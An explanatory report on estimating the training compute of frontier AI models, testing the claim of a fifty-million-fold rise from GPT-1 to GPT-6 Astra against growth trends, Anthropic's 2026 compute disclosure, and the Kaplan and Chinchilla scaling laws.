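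Going from size to training compute makes the error worse. A developer who wants the lowest loss for a given budget increases the text roughly in proportion to the parameters. With *k* tokens per parameter, D = *k*N and

C = 6*k*N².

An estimate of N that is twice too high therefore makes C four times too high, and *k* is itself a guess.

### Test scores as clues to compute

Epoch AI also has a method that needs only benchmark scores, meaning results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or programming.

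1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that gives the score as a function of compute.
3. Read the curve backwards for the undisclosed model, from its score to a compute value.
4. Leave out some of the scores to see whether the result holds up, and combine it with whatever is known about the developer's chips.

The method assumes that the undisclosed model was trained as efficiently as the known ones. If its developer had better methods, the estimate of its compute will be too high, because the improvement will be attributed to compute. For this reason, Epoch AI used only reference models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family when estimating compute for the leading models of 2024. It also advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, where they would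 be circular.

Compute estimates also depend on which benchmarks are used. Artificial Analysis gave Astra a score of 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. Anyone inferring training compute from the first index would conclude that OpenAI used no more for Astra than for Sol. The second index would suggest that it used more for Astra than for Sol, and more than Anthropic used for Fable 5.1.

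Reinforcement learning weakens the link between scores and pretraining in particular. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by 机器之心, a Chinese outlet that covers AI.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train Claude. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. McCandlish later clarified that this figure covers post-training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The estimate for Astra is about nine times 10²⁶ FLOP.

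"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and McCandlish did not name the models. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who regularly estimates the compute of undisclosed models, argued in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶. Nesov thinks McCandlish's statement probably applies to some models in the next tier down, most likely Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

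Nesov had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models, partly from their price and the likely cost of running them. The disclosure changed nearly every input to that estimate. The compute in the right-hand column is calculated from the revised parameter and token counts.

| Nesov's guesses for Claude Opus 4 | Before the disclosure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
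| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips needed, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of chip capacity achieved when serving users | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The price of the service is the same in both columns. Two training runs that differ fourfold in compute fit that price about equally well, as long as the model trained with less compute runs less efficiently on the chips that serve it. Nesov made the revision after learning what the answer had to be, so the new figures are not a successful prediction, but they do show how loosely the price constrains estimates of training compute.

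The revision also lowered Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 is still 3 × 10²⁶. Anthropic may also have made some releases by continuing to train an earlier model. The total for such a release depends on whether the earlier training is counted, as it is under Epoch AI's rules.

Anthropic attributes its low totals to better methods. Kaplan (2026) published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on the same day as McCandlish's statement. The essay discusses how laboratories could measure progress in order to slow it down when necessary. Kaplan thinks algorithmic improvements have driven so much of the recent growth in capability that pretraining loss is a far better guide to it than total training compute. 机器之心 also reports that Kaplan expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier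 without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any single run. Such a developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic training data.

If Kaplan is right, a benchmark score measures something closer to effective compute than to the number of operations. A curve fitted to less efficient models therefore gives the compute that the developers of those models would have needed to reach the score. McCandlish, who has no access to competitors' figures, believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. If so, a curve fitted to competitors' models will overestimate Claude's compute, and one fitted to Claude will underestimate theirs. Choosing reference models of equal efficiency would solve the problem, but calculating an undisclosed model's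 efficiency requires its training compute, which is the quantity being estimated.

An error of this size can have legal consequences. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models. Nesov's first estimate put the Opus 4 models well above that threshold, and the second puts them below it. Epoch AI has projected that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, though it is uncertain about future chip prices, the length of runs and how developers will divide compute among models. The count could be lower if other companies follow Anthropic in getting more from smaller runs. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, even though McCandlish expects this to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'.

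None of this directly affects the Astra calculation, which uses chips and time. But it weakens the supporting argument that a model this capable must have needed something like 10²⁷ FLOP.

### How the errors combine

A growth factor inherits the errors of both estimates. Suppose the compute of GPT-1 could be wrong by a factor of *a* either way and that of Astra by a factor of *b*. In the worst case the errors point in opposite directions and the ratio is wrong by *a* × *b*. If the errors are independent, that is unlikely, and a better measure of the combined factor *c* comes from adding the squares of the logarithms:

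ln *c* = √((ln *a*)² + (ln *b*)²).

For a factor of 5 on GPT-1 and 3 on Astra, *c* is about 7, whereas the worst case is 15. Applied to fifty million, the two rules give these ranges:

| Error in GPT-1 | Error in Astra | Range if errors are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor of 5 | factor of 3 | 7 million to 350 million | 3.3 million to 750 million |
| factor of 5 | factor of 5 | 5 million to 490 million | 2 million to 1.25 billion |

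An uncertainty factor of 3 to 5 for Astra is much narrower than Epoch AI's speculative class, but it is reasonable if the reported chip count is right. Uncertainty factors of 2 for the duration, 2 for the number format and 1.3 for utilization combine to just under 3 by the same formula. The upper value of 5 also allows for uncertainty about how many of the chips ran throughout and how much reinforcement learning the total includes.

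Applying an uncertainty factor of 5 in both directions to GPT-1 ignores the fact that OpenAI's own total is much better supported than the one in Bhatia's list. OpenAI's total gives a multiple of about 11 million. If the Astra estimate could be off by a factor of 3 either way, the multiple ranges from roughly 3 million to 36 million. A factor of 5 widens that to 2 million to 58 million. Fifty million is outside the narrower range and near the top of the wider one.

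No plausible error in these estimates would make a fifty-million-fold rise in five years correct. Even at peak speed for 100 days, the 25,000 A100s reported for GPT-4 could perform only 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. For GPT-4 to have used fifty million times GPT-1's compute, the leaked account of its hardware would have to be too low by a factor of more than 13 using Bhatia's figure for GPT-1, or about 60 using OpenAI's.

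## Turning estimates into a growth rate

Fifty million is a total, and comparing it with other estimates requires a yearly rate. If training compute grew by a factor F in *t* years, the average growth factor per year is

g = F^(1/*t*),

and the doubling time, in years, is

*t* × ln 2 / ln F.

Both formulas use only the first and last model, so they give the same answer whether compute rose steadily or in a single jump.

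### Fifty million over five years and over eight

With F = 50 million and *t* = 5, compute would grow about 35-fold every year, doubling every 2.3 months. But GPT-1 came out in June 2018, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported Astra's release on 3 September 2026. If compute rose by the same multiple over those eight and a quarter years, it grew 8.6-fold a year, doubling every 3.9 months.

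Both rates are well above the trend for the largest language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated 5 November 2026, puts that trend at fivefold growth a year since 2020. The table shows the total growth that several constant rates would produce.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after five years | Time to reach fifty million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 243 | 16.1 years |
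| 4 | 6.0 months | 1,024 | 12.8 years |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 3,125 | 11.0 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 7,776 | 9.9 years |
| 8.6 | 3.9 months | about 46,000 | 8.25 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 100,000 | 7.7 years |
| 35 | 2.3 months | 50 million | 5 years |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the yearly growth factor in training compute is 4 to 6, which compounds to a 1,000- to 7,800-fold rise over five years. Even at the average rate from GPT-1 to Astra, compute would rise only about 46,000-fold in five years.

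Over a long period, errors in the compute estimates affect the yearly rate much less than they affect the total multiple. If the GPT-1-to-Astra multiple were wrong by a factor of 5, the yearly rate would be wrong by a factor of 5^(1/8.25), or 1.22, so the correct rate would be between 7.1 and 10.4. Replacing Bhatia's figure for GPT-1 with OpenAI's own lowers the rate from 8.6 to 7.2. Over two years, a fivefold error in the multiple would more than double the yearly rate or cut it by more than half. Getting the period wrong has a far larger effect than these errors in the GPT-1-to-Astra estimate, since using five years instead of 8.25 raises the rate from 8.6 to 35.

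### How the choice of models decides the rate

A yearly rate still depends heavily on which two models it is calculated from. The next table uses compute totals and dates from Epoch AI's list of notable models, except for Astra's and the higher of two totals for AlphaGo Zero. Astra's published total is "almost 10²⁷", so the calculation uses 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| From | To | Years | Multiple | Growth per year | Doubling time |
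|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4.8 | 1.2 million | 18.5 | 2.9 months |
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 8.3 | 53 million | 8.6 | 3.9 months |
| ResNeXt-101 (May 2018) | GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 110,000 | 4.0 | 6.0 months |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017), lower total | GPT-6 Astra | 8.9 | 1.5 million | 5.0 | 5.2 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, higher total | GPT-6 Astra | 8.9 | 4,500 | 2.6 | 8.8 months |
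| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.1 | 1,600 | 4.2 | 5.8 months |
| FLAN 137B (September 2021) | GPT-6 Astra | 5.0 | 475 | 3.4 | 6.7 months |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (December 2021) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.7 | 950 | 4.3 | 5.7 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-6 Astra | 3.5 | 45 | 3.0 | 7.6 months |

The two windows that start with GPT-1 have by far the fastest growth, because GPT-1 was a small run even for 2018. The largest run in Epoch AI's list for that year is a version of ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition network that came out a month before GPT-1 and took 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 480 times as much. The 53-million-fold rise from GPT-1 to Astra is therefore this 480-fold gap multiplied by the 110,000-fold rise in the largest run since then. The rise in the largest run works out at fourfold a year. If OpenAI's own total for GPT-1 is right, the gap was only about 100-fold, but the largest run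 still grew fourfold a year.

The steps between OpenAI's models also show the catching up. By Epoch AI's totals, compute rose about 100-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-2 in less than nine months, about 160-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in the next 15 months, and about 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in almost three years. Compute multiplied by 53 a year in the step to GPT-3, by 4.5 in the step to GPT-4 and by 3.0 in the step to Astra, so the overall average of 8.6 doesn't describe any of them.

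The natural starting point for a window of exactly five years ending with Astra is FLAN 137B, a Google language model that appeared on 3 September 2021. Its training run was the largest in Epoch AI's list up to that date, at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Astra used about 475 times as much. Starting from ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a Baidu model from that December, doubles the multiple to 950. A fifty-million-fold rise over those five years would require the largest run of September 2021 to have used about as much compute as GPT-1, which was already three years old.

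AlphaGo Zero appears twice because published estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of about 300. Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 needed 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That implies about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, much closer to what OpenAI assumed in 2018.

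AlphaGo Zero learned by playing Go against itself, and according to Epoch AI, simulating those games took most of its training compute. The lower total probably leaves the games out. Training compute has grown 2.6-fold a year since October 2017 if the games count as training, and fivefold a year if they don't. The same question about what to count now arises for reinforcement learning in language models, where the model also generates much of its own training data.

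### Fitting a line through many models

Researchers usually avoid relying on two models by fitting a line through many. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale, so they fit

log₁₀ C = *a* + *b* × date,

where *b* is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. The yearly factor is 10^*b*. A slope of 0.6 means fourfold growth, and 0.7 means fivefold.

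The standard method, least squares, picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope is

*b* = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²,

where *t*ᵢ is the date of model *i*, *y*ᵢ is the logarithm of its training compute, and *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. Because of the factor *t*ᵢ − *t̄*, a model in the middle of the period hardly affects the slope, while one near either end can move it a lot. An unusually large run makes growth look faster if it comes at the end of the sample and slower if it comes at the beginning.

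The choice of sample matters just as much. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it appears in a paper with more than 1,000 citations, sets a record on a recognized benchmark, has historical importance or sees significant use in a product. Models that meet these criteria vary widely in training compute. The 2023 list includes PeptideBERT, a small biology model trained with 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which came out just over three months later and used a billion times as much compute.

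A second approach is to include a model only if it was among the *n* largest by training compute at its release. Epoch AI varied *n* from 5 to 20 on data from 2010 to May 2024, and the growth rate changed little, staying between 5.15- and 5.44-fold a year. Changing the type of rule has a larger effect. On the same data, training compute grew 4.1-fold a year across all notable models and 5.3-fold across the running top 10. An older Epoch AI rule, which picked models well above the average for their time, would have given 3.7-fold. Over five years, 3.7-fold annual growth compounds to about 700-fold, and 5.3-fold to about 4,200-fold.

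The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, almost twice as fast as that of frontier AI models as a whole. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth to language models' low starting point. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when GPT-3 brought language models level with the largest models of other kinds. The growth rate from GPT-1 to Astra combines the faster growth before mid-2020 with the slower growth afterward.

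### What the intervals cover

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis and the paper by Sevilla and colleagues both calculate their intervals by bootstrapping. 1,000 times over, they draw a random sample from the models in their data, allowing repeats, and fit the line again. The spread of the slopes gives the interval. Sevilla and colleagues also multiply every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 each time, to allow for errors in the estimates.

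Such intervals can be wide for short periods. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. These intervals also apply to the trend, not to individual models. In a later fit to 428 notable models, release date explained only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute.

Bootstrapping cannot detect errors that all point in the same direction. If every estimate were three times too high, the line would move up but its slope would stay the same. Errors that grow over time would change the slope, and they are plausible because companies now disclose less. Suppose the estimates for 2020 were right and those for 2026 were three times too high, with the error growing steadily in between. True growth of 4.2-fold a year would then look like fivefold growth. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models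 is a reason to take an error in this direction seriously.

Fitting a single line also assumes that the growth rate never changed. Epoch AI tested alternatives with a bend, a jump, or accelerating growth. It compared them partly by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit but penalizes each extra parameter. For notable models, none reliably did better than the straight line. For the running top 10, a version with a bend or a jump came out best in every bootstrap sample.

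Growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018, although the 80% interval for the date of the change runs from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could scale up quickly before then because their experiments were small compared with the hardware already available. Going much beyond 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. The 2018 version of ResNeXt-101 used just under that much compute.

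### The main published trends

The next table gives the published fits and the growth each would imply over five years. The intervals are 95% for Sevilla and colleagues and 90% for the others.

| Source | Sample | Period | Growth per year (interval) | Doubling time | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | about 15 large, well-known runs | 2012–2017 | about 11 (none given) | 3.4 months | 180,000 |
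| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4 (3.8–5.3) | 5.6 months | 1,600 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale models | late 2015–2022 | 2.3 (1.6–3.0) | 9.9 months | 64 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months | 1,200 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | running top 10 | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months | 4,200 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | running top 10 | about 2018–May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months | 1,300 |
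| Epoch AI, 2025 | 428 notable models | 2010–2025 | 4.7 (4.3–5.2) | 5.4 months | 2,300 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | running top 5 language models | since 2020 | 5 (4–6) | 5.2 months | 3,100 |

Epoch AI summed up its 2024 results as growth in training compute of four to five times a year. It found similar rates for the largest models from OpenAI, at 5.3 times a year, and Google DeepMind, at 4.9. Meta's rate was higher, at 7.1, with an interval of 4.8 to 10.1.

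According to the dashboard, the trend line for the top five language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At fivefold growth a year, that increase takes 5.7 years, so it is consistent with a 3,125-fold increase over five years.

Even the fastest trend in the table, OpenAI's, would produce less than a two-hundredth of a fifty-million-fold rise in five years. Epoch AI did publish one interval that includes 35-fold growth a year. It comes from a fit to OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, which gave 10.9-fold annual growth with an interval of 4.0 to 62.6. The fit uses only five models, so it is weak support for any particular rate. Epoch AI calls it extremely noisy and thinks a trend that slows over time would describe those models better.

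### Why OpenAI's 2018 trend did not last

OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. AI Impacts, a research project that preserves part of OpenAI's original text, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months, and 3.43 months for the line of best fit. OpenAI's current version gives 3.4 months.

Growth slowed almost immediately after AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov compared AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, and concluded that the doubling time had lengthened to more than two years. If compute had kept doubling every 3.43 months, the largest training run would have reached about 3 × 10³² FLOP by September 2026, more than 300,000 times the estimate for Astra.

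OpenAI went wrong mainly by assuming that the growth rate it measured would continue, and less by having too little data. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which summarizes the paper by Sevilla and colleagues, points out that OpenAI had only about 15 models. With more than 120, the doubling time since 2010 was nearly six months. But an appendix to the paper shows that OpenAI's estimate was about right for the period it studied. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted 31 models from those years, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2.

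OpenAI warned that past trends were not enough to predict how long growth would continue, and it expected cost to limit growth eventually. But it thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Its reasons included new AI chips and companies' ability to pay for much larger runs. It noted that the hardware for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars.

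Sevilla and colleagues think that OpenAI's sample mixed two groups of models. Around the end of 2015, large companies began training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary runs used, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. Fitting a single line through both groups makes this one-time jump look like part of a steady trend. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. If those are anywhere near right, DeepMind spent an exceptional amount on one result, and a few years of growth in ordinary budgets could not have continued the trend at the same pace.

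Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the division into two groups. They first picked the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection. They suggest possible reasons for slower growth among large-scale models, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets and the possibility that companies kept their biggest models secret.

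AlphaGo Zero made growth look faster in OpenAI's sample, where it came at the end, but it makes growth look slower in a later sample that runs from 2016 to 2022, where it comes near the beginning. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master when it calculated the 4.2-fold rate for the years since 2018, because it considers game-playing systems poor examples of modern machine learning. Including the two programs lowers the rate to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's reason was easier to defend in 2024, before reinforcement learning took up a large part of the compute for language models.

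### The pause after GPT-4

Growth since 2020 has also been uneven. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra set a record of 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, and no model in Epoch AI's list passed it for 14 months. In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which was trained with an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the compute used in the largest run grew 4.3-fold a year, so the record had nearly returned to the trend.

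The compute behind the best-performing models grew much more slowly. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Fivefold annual growth over that period would have multiplied compute by 56. A trend line for the largest runs can keep rising during such a period because the models trained with the most compute are not always the best.

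OpenAI tried to keep scaling with GPT-4.5, which came out in the same month as Grok 3. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used around a hundred times as much as the one before. Transformer describes the reception as disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI judged the model worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

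OpenAI had turned to the new post-training methods, which at first used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so their compute could grow several-fold without adding much to the total for training. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something quickly, and Epoch AI doubts that OpenAI had the time, data or spare compute to use the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

This could hold down the total only for a while. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches it in eight months, and further increases then add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore did not expect the pace to last much more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Astra's estimated compute is about 4.5 times that of GPT-4.5.

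Whether Astra puts growth back on its earlier path depends on the rate. In 2024 Epoch AI checked its trend by starting from GPT-3 and calculating how large later models should be if compute grew four- or fivefold a year. The results for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra were close to the estimates. The same calculation works for newer models:

| Model | Release | Fourfold growth from GPT-3 (FLOP) | Fivefold growth from GPT-3 (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) |
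|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 × 10²⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁶ |

Astra is the only one below the range. At fourfold growth, the largest run would have reached Astra's total about six months earlier, in March 2026. That is weak evidence of a slowdown, since the Astra estimate could easily be too low by a factor of 2, and another company may have trained a larger model without publishing enough for an estimate. Those explanations are less likely to account for the eightfold gap between Astra and the fivefold line. GPT-3 is a high starting point, though, because it used nearly three times as much compute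 as any earlier model in Epoch AI's list. A line through several models from 2020 would start lower and rise faster.

The long gap between GPT-4 and Astra also fits what You told Transformer before Astra's release. For compute to increase a hundredfold every two years, it would have to grow tenfold a year, which You called unrealistic, but You thought a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible. At the time, You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Astra came close to that total in September 2026, three and a half years after GPT-4 and with 45 times its compute, but Astra's total probably includes reinforcement learning.

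## How scaling laws divide compute between model size and data

A scaling law predicts the loss achievable with a given amount of pretraining compute. It contains no dates, prices or chip counts, so it can't confirm or rule out a fifty-million-fold rise in five years. Developers usually know in advance how many chips they will have and for how long, and they use the law to choose the model size and amount of text for that compute budget. The law also predicts how far the loss should have fallen if compute really rose that much, and how much larger the model and its training data should have become.

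### Fitting a law to small runs

The largest models are too expensive to train more than once, so researchers fit the law to smaller ones and extrapolate.

1. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the final loss of each.
2. They choose a formula, usually a power law plus a constant, such as L = E + K/C^γ. Here E is the irreducible loss, and K and γ are positive numbers.
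3. They search by computer for the values of E, K and γ that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones.
4. They predict the loss of a larger run that played no part in the fit. If the prediction is good, they extrapolate further.

Subtracting E leaves the reducible loss, which shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute and so plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The exponents are small. If γ is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 11%, and if γ is 0.18, by 34%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends using such a law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between ranges of experiments.

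Extrapolation can still be very accurate. Marin, an open project that trains language models, registered a forecast of the final loss before its largest Delphi run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss and needed only a three-hundredth of the run's compute.

Estimating the compute needed to reach a given loss is much less reliable than predicting loss from compute. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted a law to each in the standard way, and then looked for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, estimates from these fits of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Loss predictions can be more reliable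 because the loss curve is so flat at large scale that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute.

### Kaplan's law: most of the compute goes to model size

The first widely used scaling law for language models came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked on Reddit. Kaplan and McCandlish also commented on Anthropic's compute in December 2026.

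They found that the shape of a model hardly mattered. At a fixed number of parameters, a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Scale mattered a great deal, and the loss followed a power law in compute:

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050,

with C in petaflop/s-days. The formula has no constant E. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to level off somewhere above zero, but they saw no sign of it in their data.

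Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. They found that the best model size rose as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. They recommended training very large models and stopping well before the loss leveled off.

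Developers largely followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, but was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly less data.

### Chinchilla's law: model size and data grow together

Two years later, DeepMind researchers concluded that these models were far too large for the amount of text they had seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of the budget by three methods:

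- **Training curves.** They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss.
- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each, with less text for the larger ones. Loss plotted against model size forms a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find the bottom.
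- **A formula for the whole surface.** They fitted the final losses of all the runs with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from its limited training data.

| Estimate | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
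| Formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

All three methods therefore imply that additional compute should be split about equally between model size and data. Based on the training curves, a compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, one with 67 billion parameters needs 1.5 trillion tokens, and one with 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens. These figures are the origin of the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

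Hoffmann and colleagues tested the law on Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. They estimated that the best model size for that budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every test.

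This was a strong test because its compute budget was almost 200 times the largest in the fixed-budget experiments, but it compared only two large models. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, which would mean that the sizes their law predicts are still somewhat too large.

### Deriving the split

The split follows from the formula and the rule C = 6ND. For a fixed budget, choosing N also determines D, which equals C/6N. Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

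L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

A larger N makes the second term smaller and the third term larger. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In words, the budget is well spent when a 1% larger model would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data would. If one side is bigger, the developer can lower the loss by moving compute to it. Solving for N and D gives

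N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)),

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). When α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the best model size grows faster than the data, and the reverse if α is larger.

Putting these values back into the formula shows how the loss falls when the developer always splits the budget in the best way:

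L − E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

For most purposes, it is enough to assume 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best model size N is the square root of C/120. For Chinchilla's 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, that is 70 billion parameters.

### What the replication corrected

The original formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods recommended about 20, the ratio with which Chinchilla was trained. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found the source of the error by refitting the formula. They had no access to DeepMind's data, so they read the position and color of 245 points from a chart in DeepMind's paper, converted the colors into losses, and excluded five outliers before fitting.

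| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Model size grows as | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Reducible loss falls as | C^−0.155 | C^−0.178 |

DeepMind's program stopped searching for the best values too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program treated the search as finished. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The mistake also explains the suspiciously narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding added to the error, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

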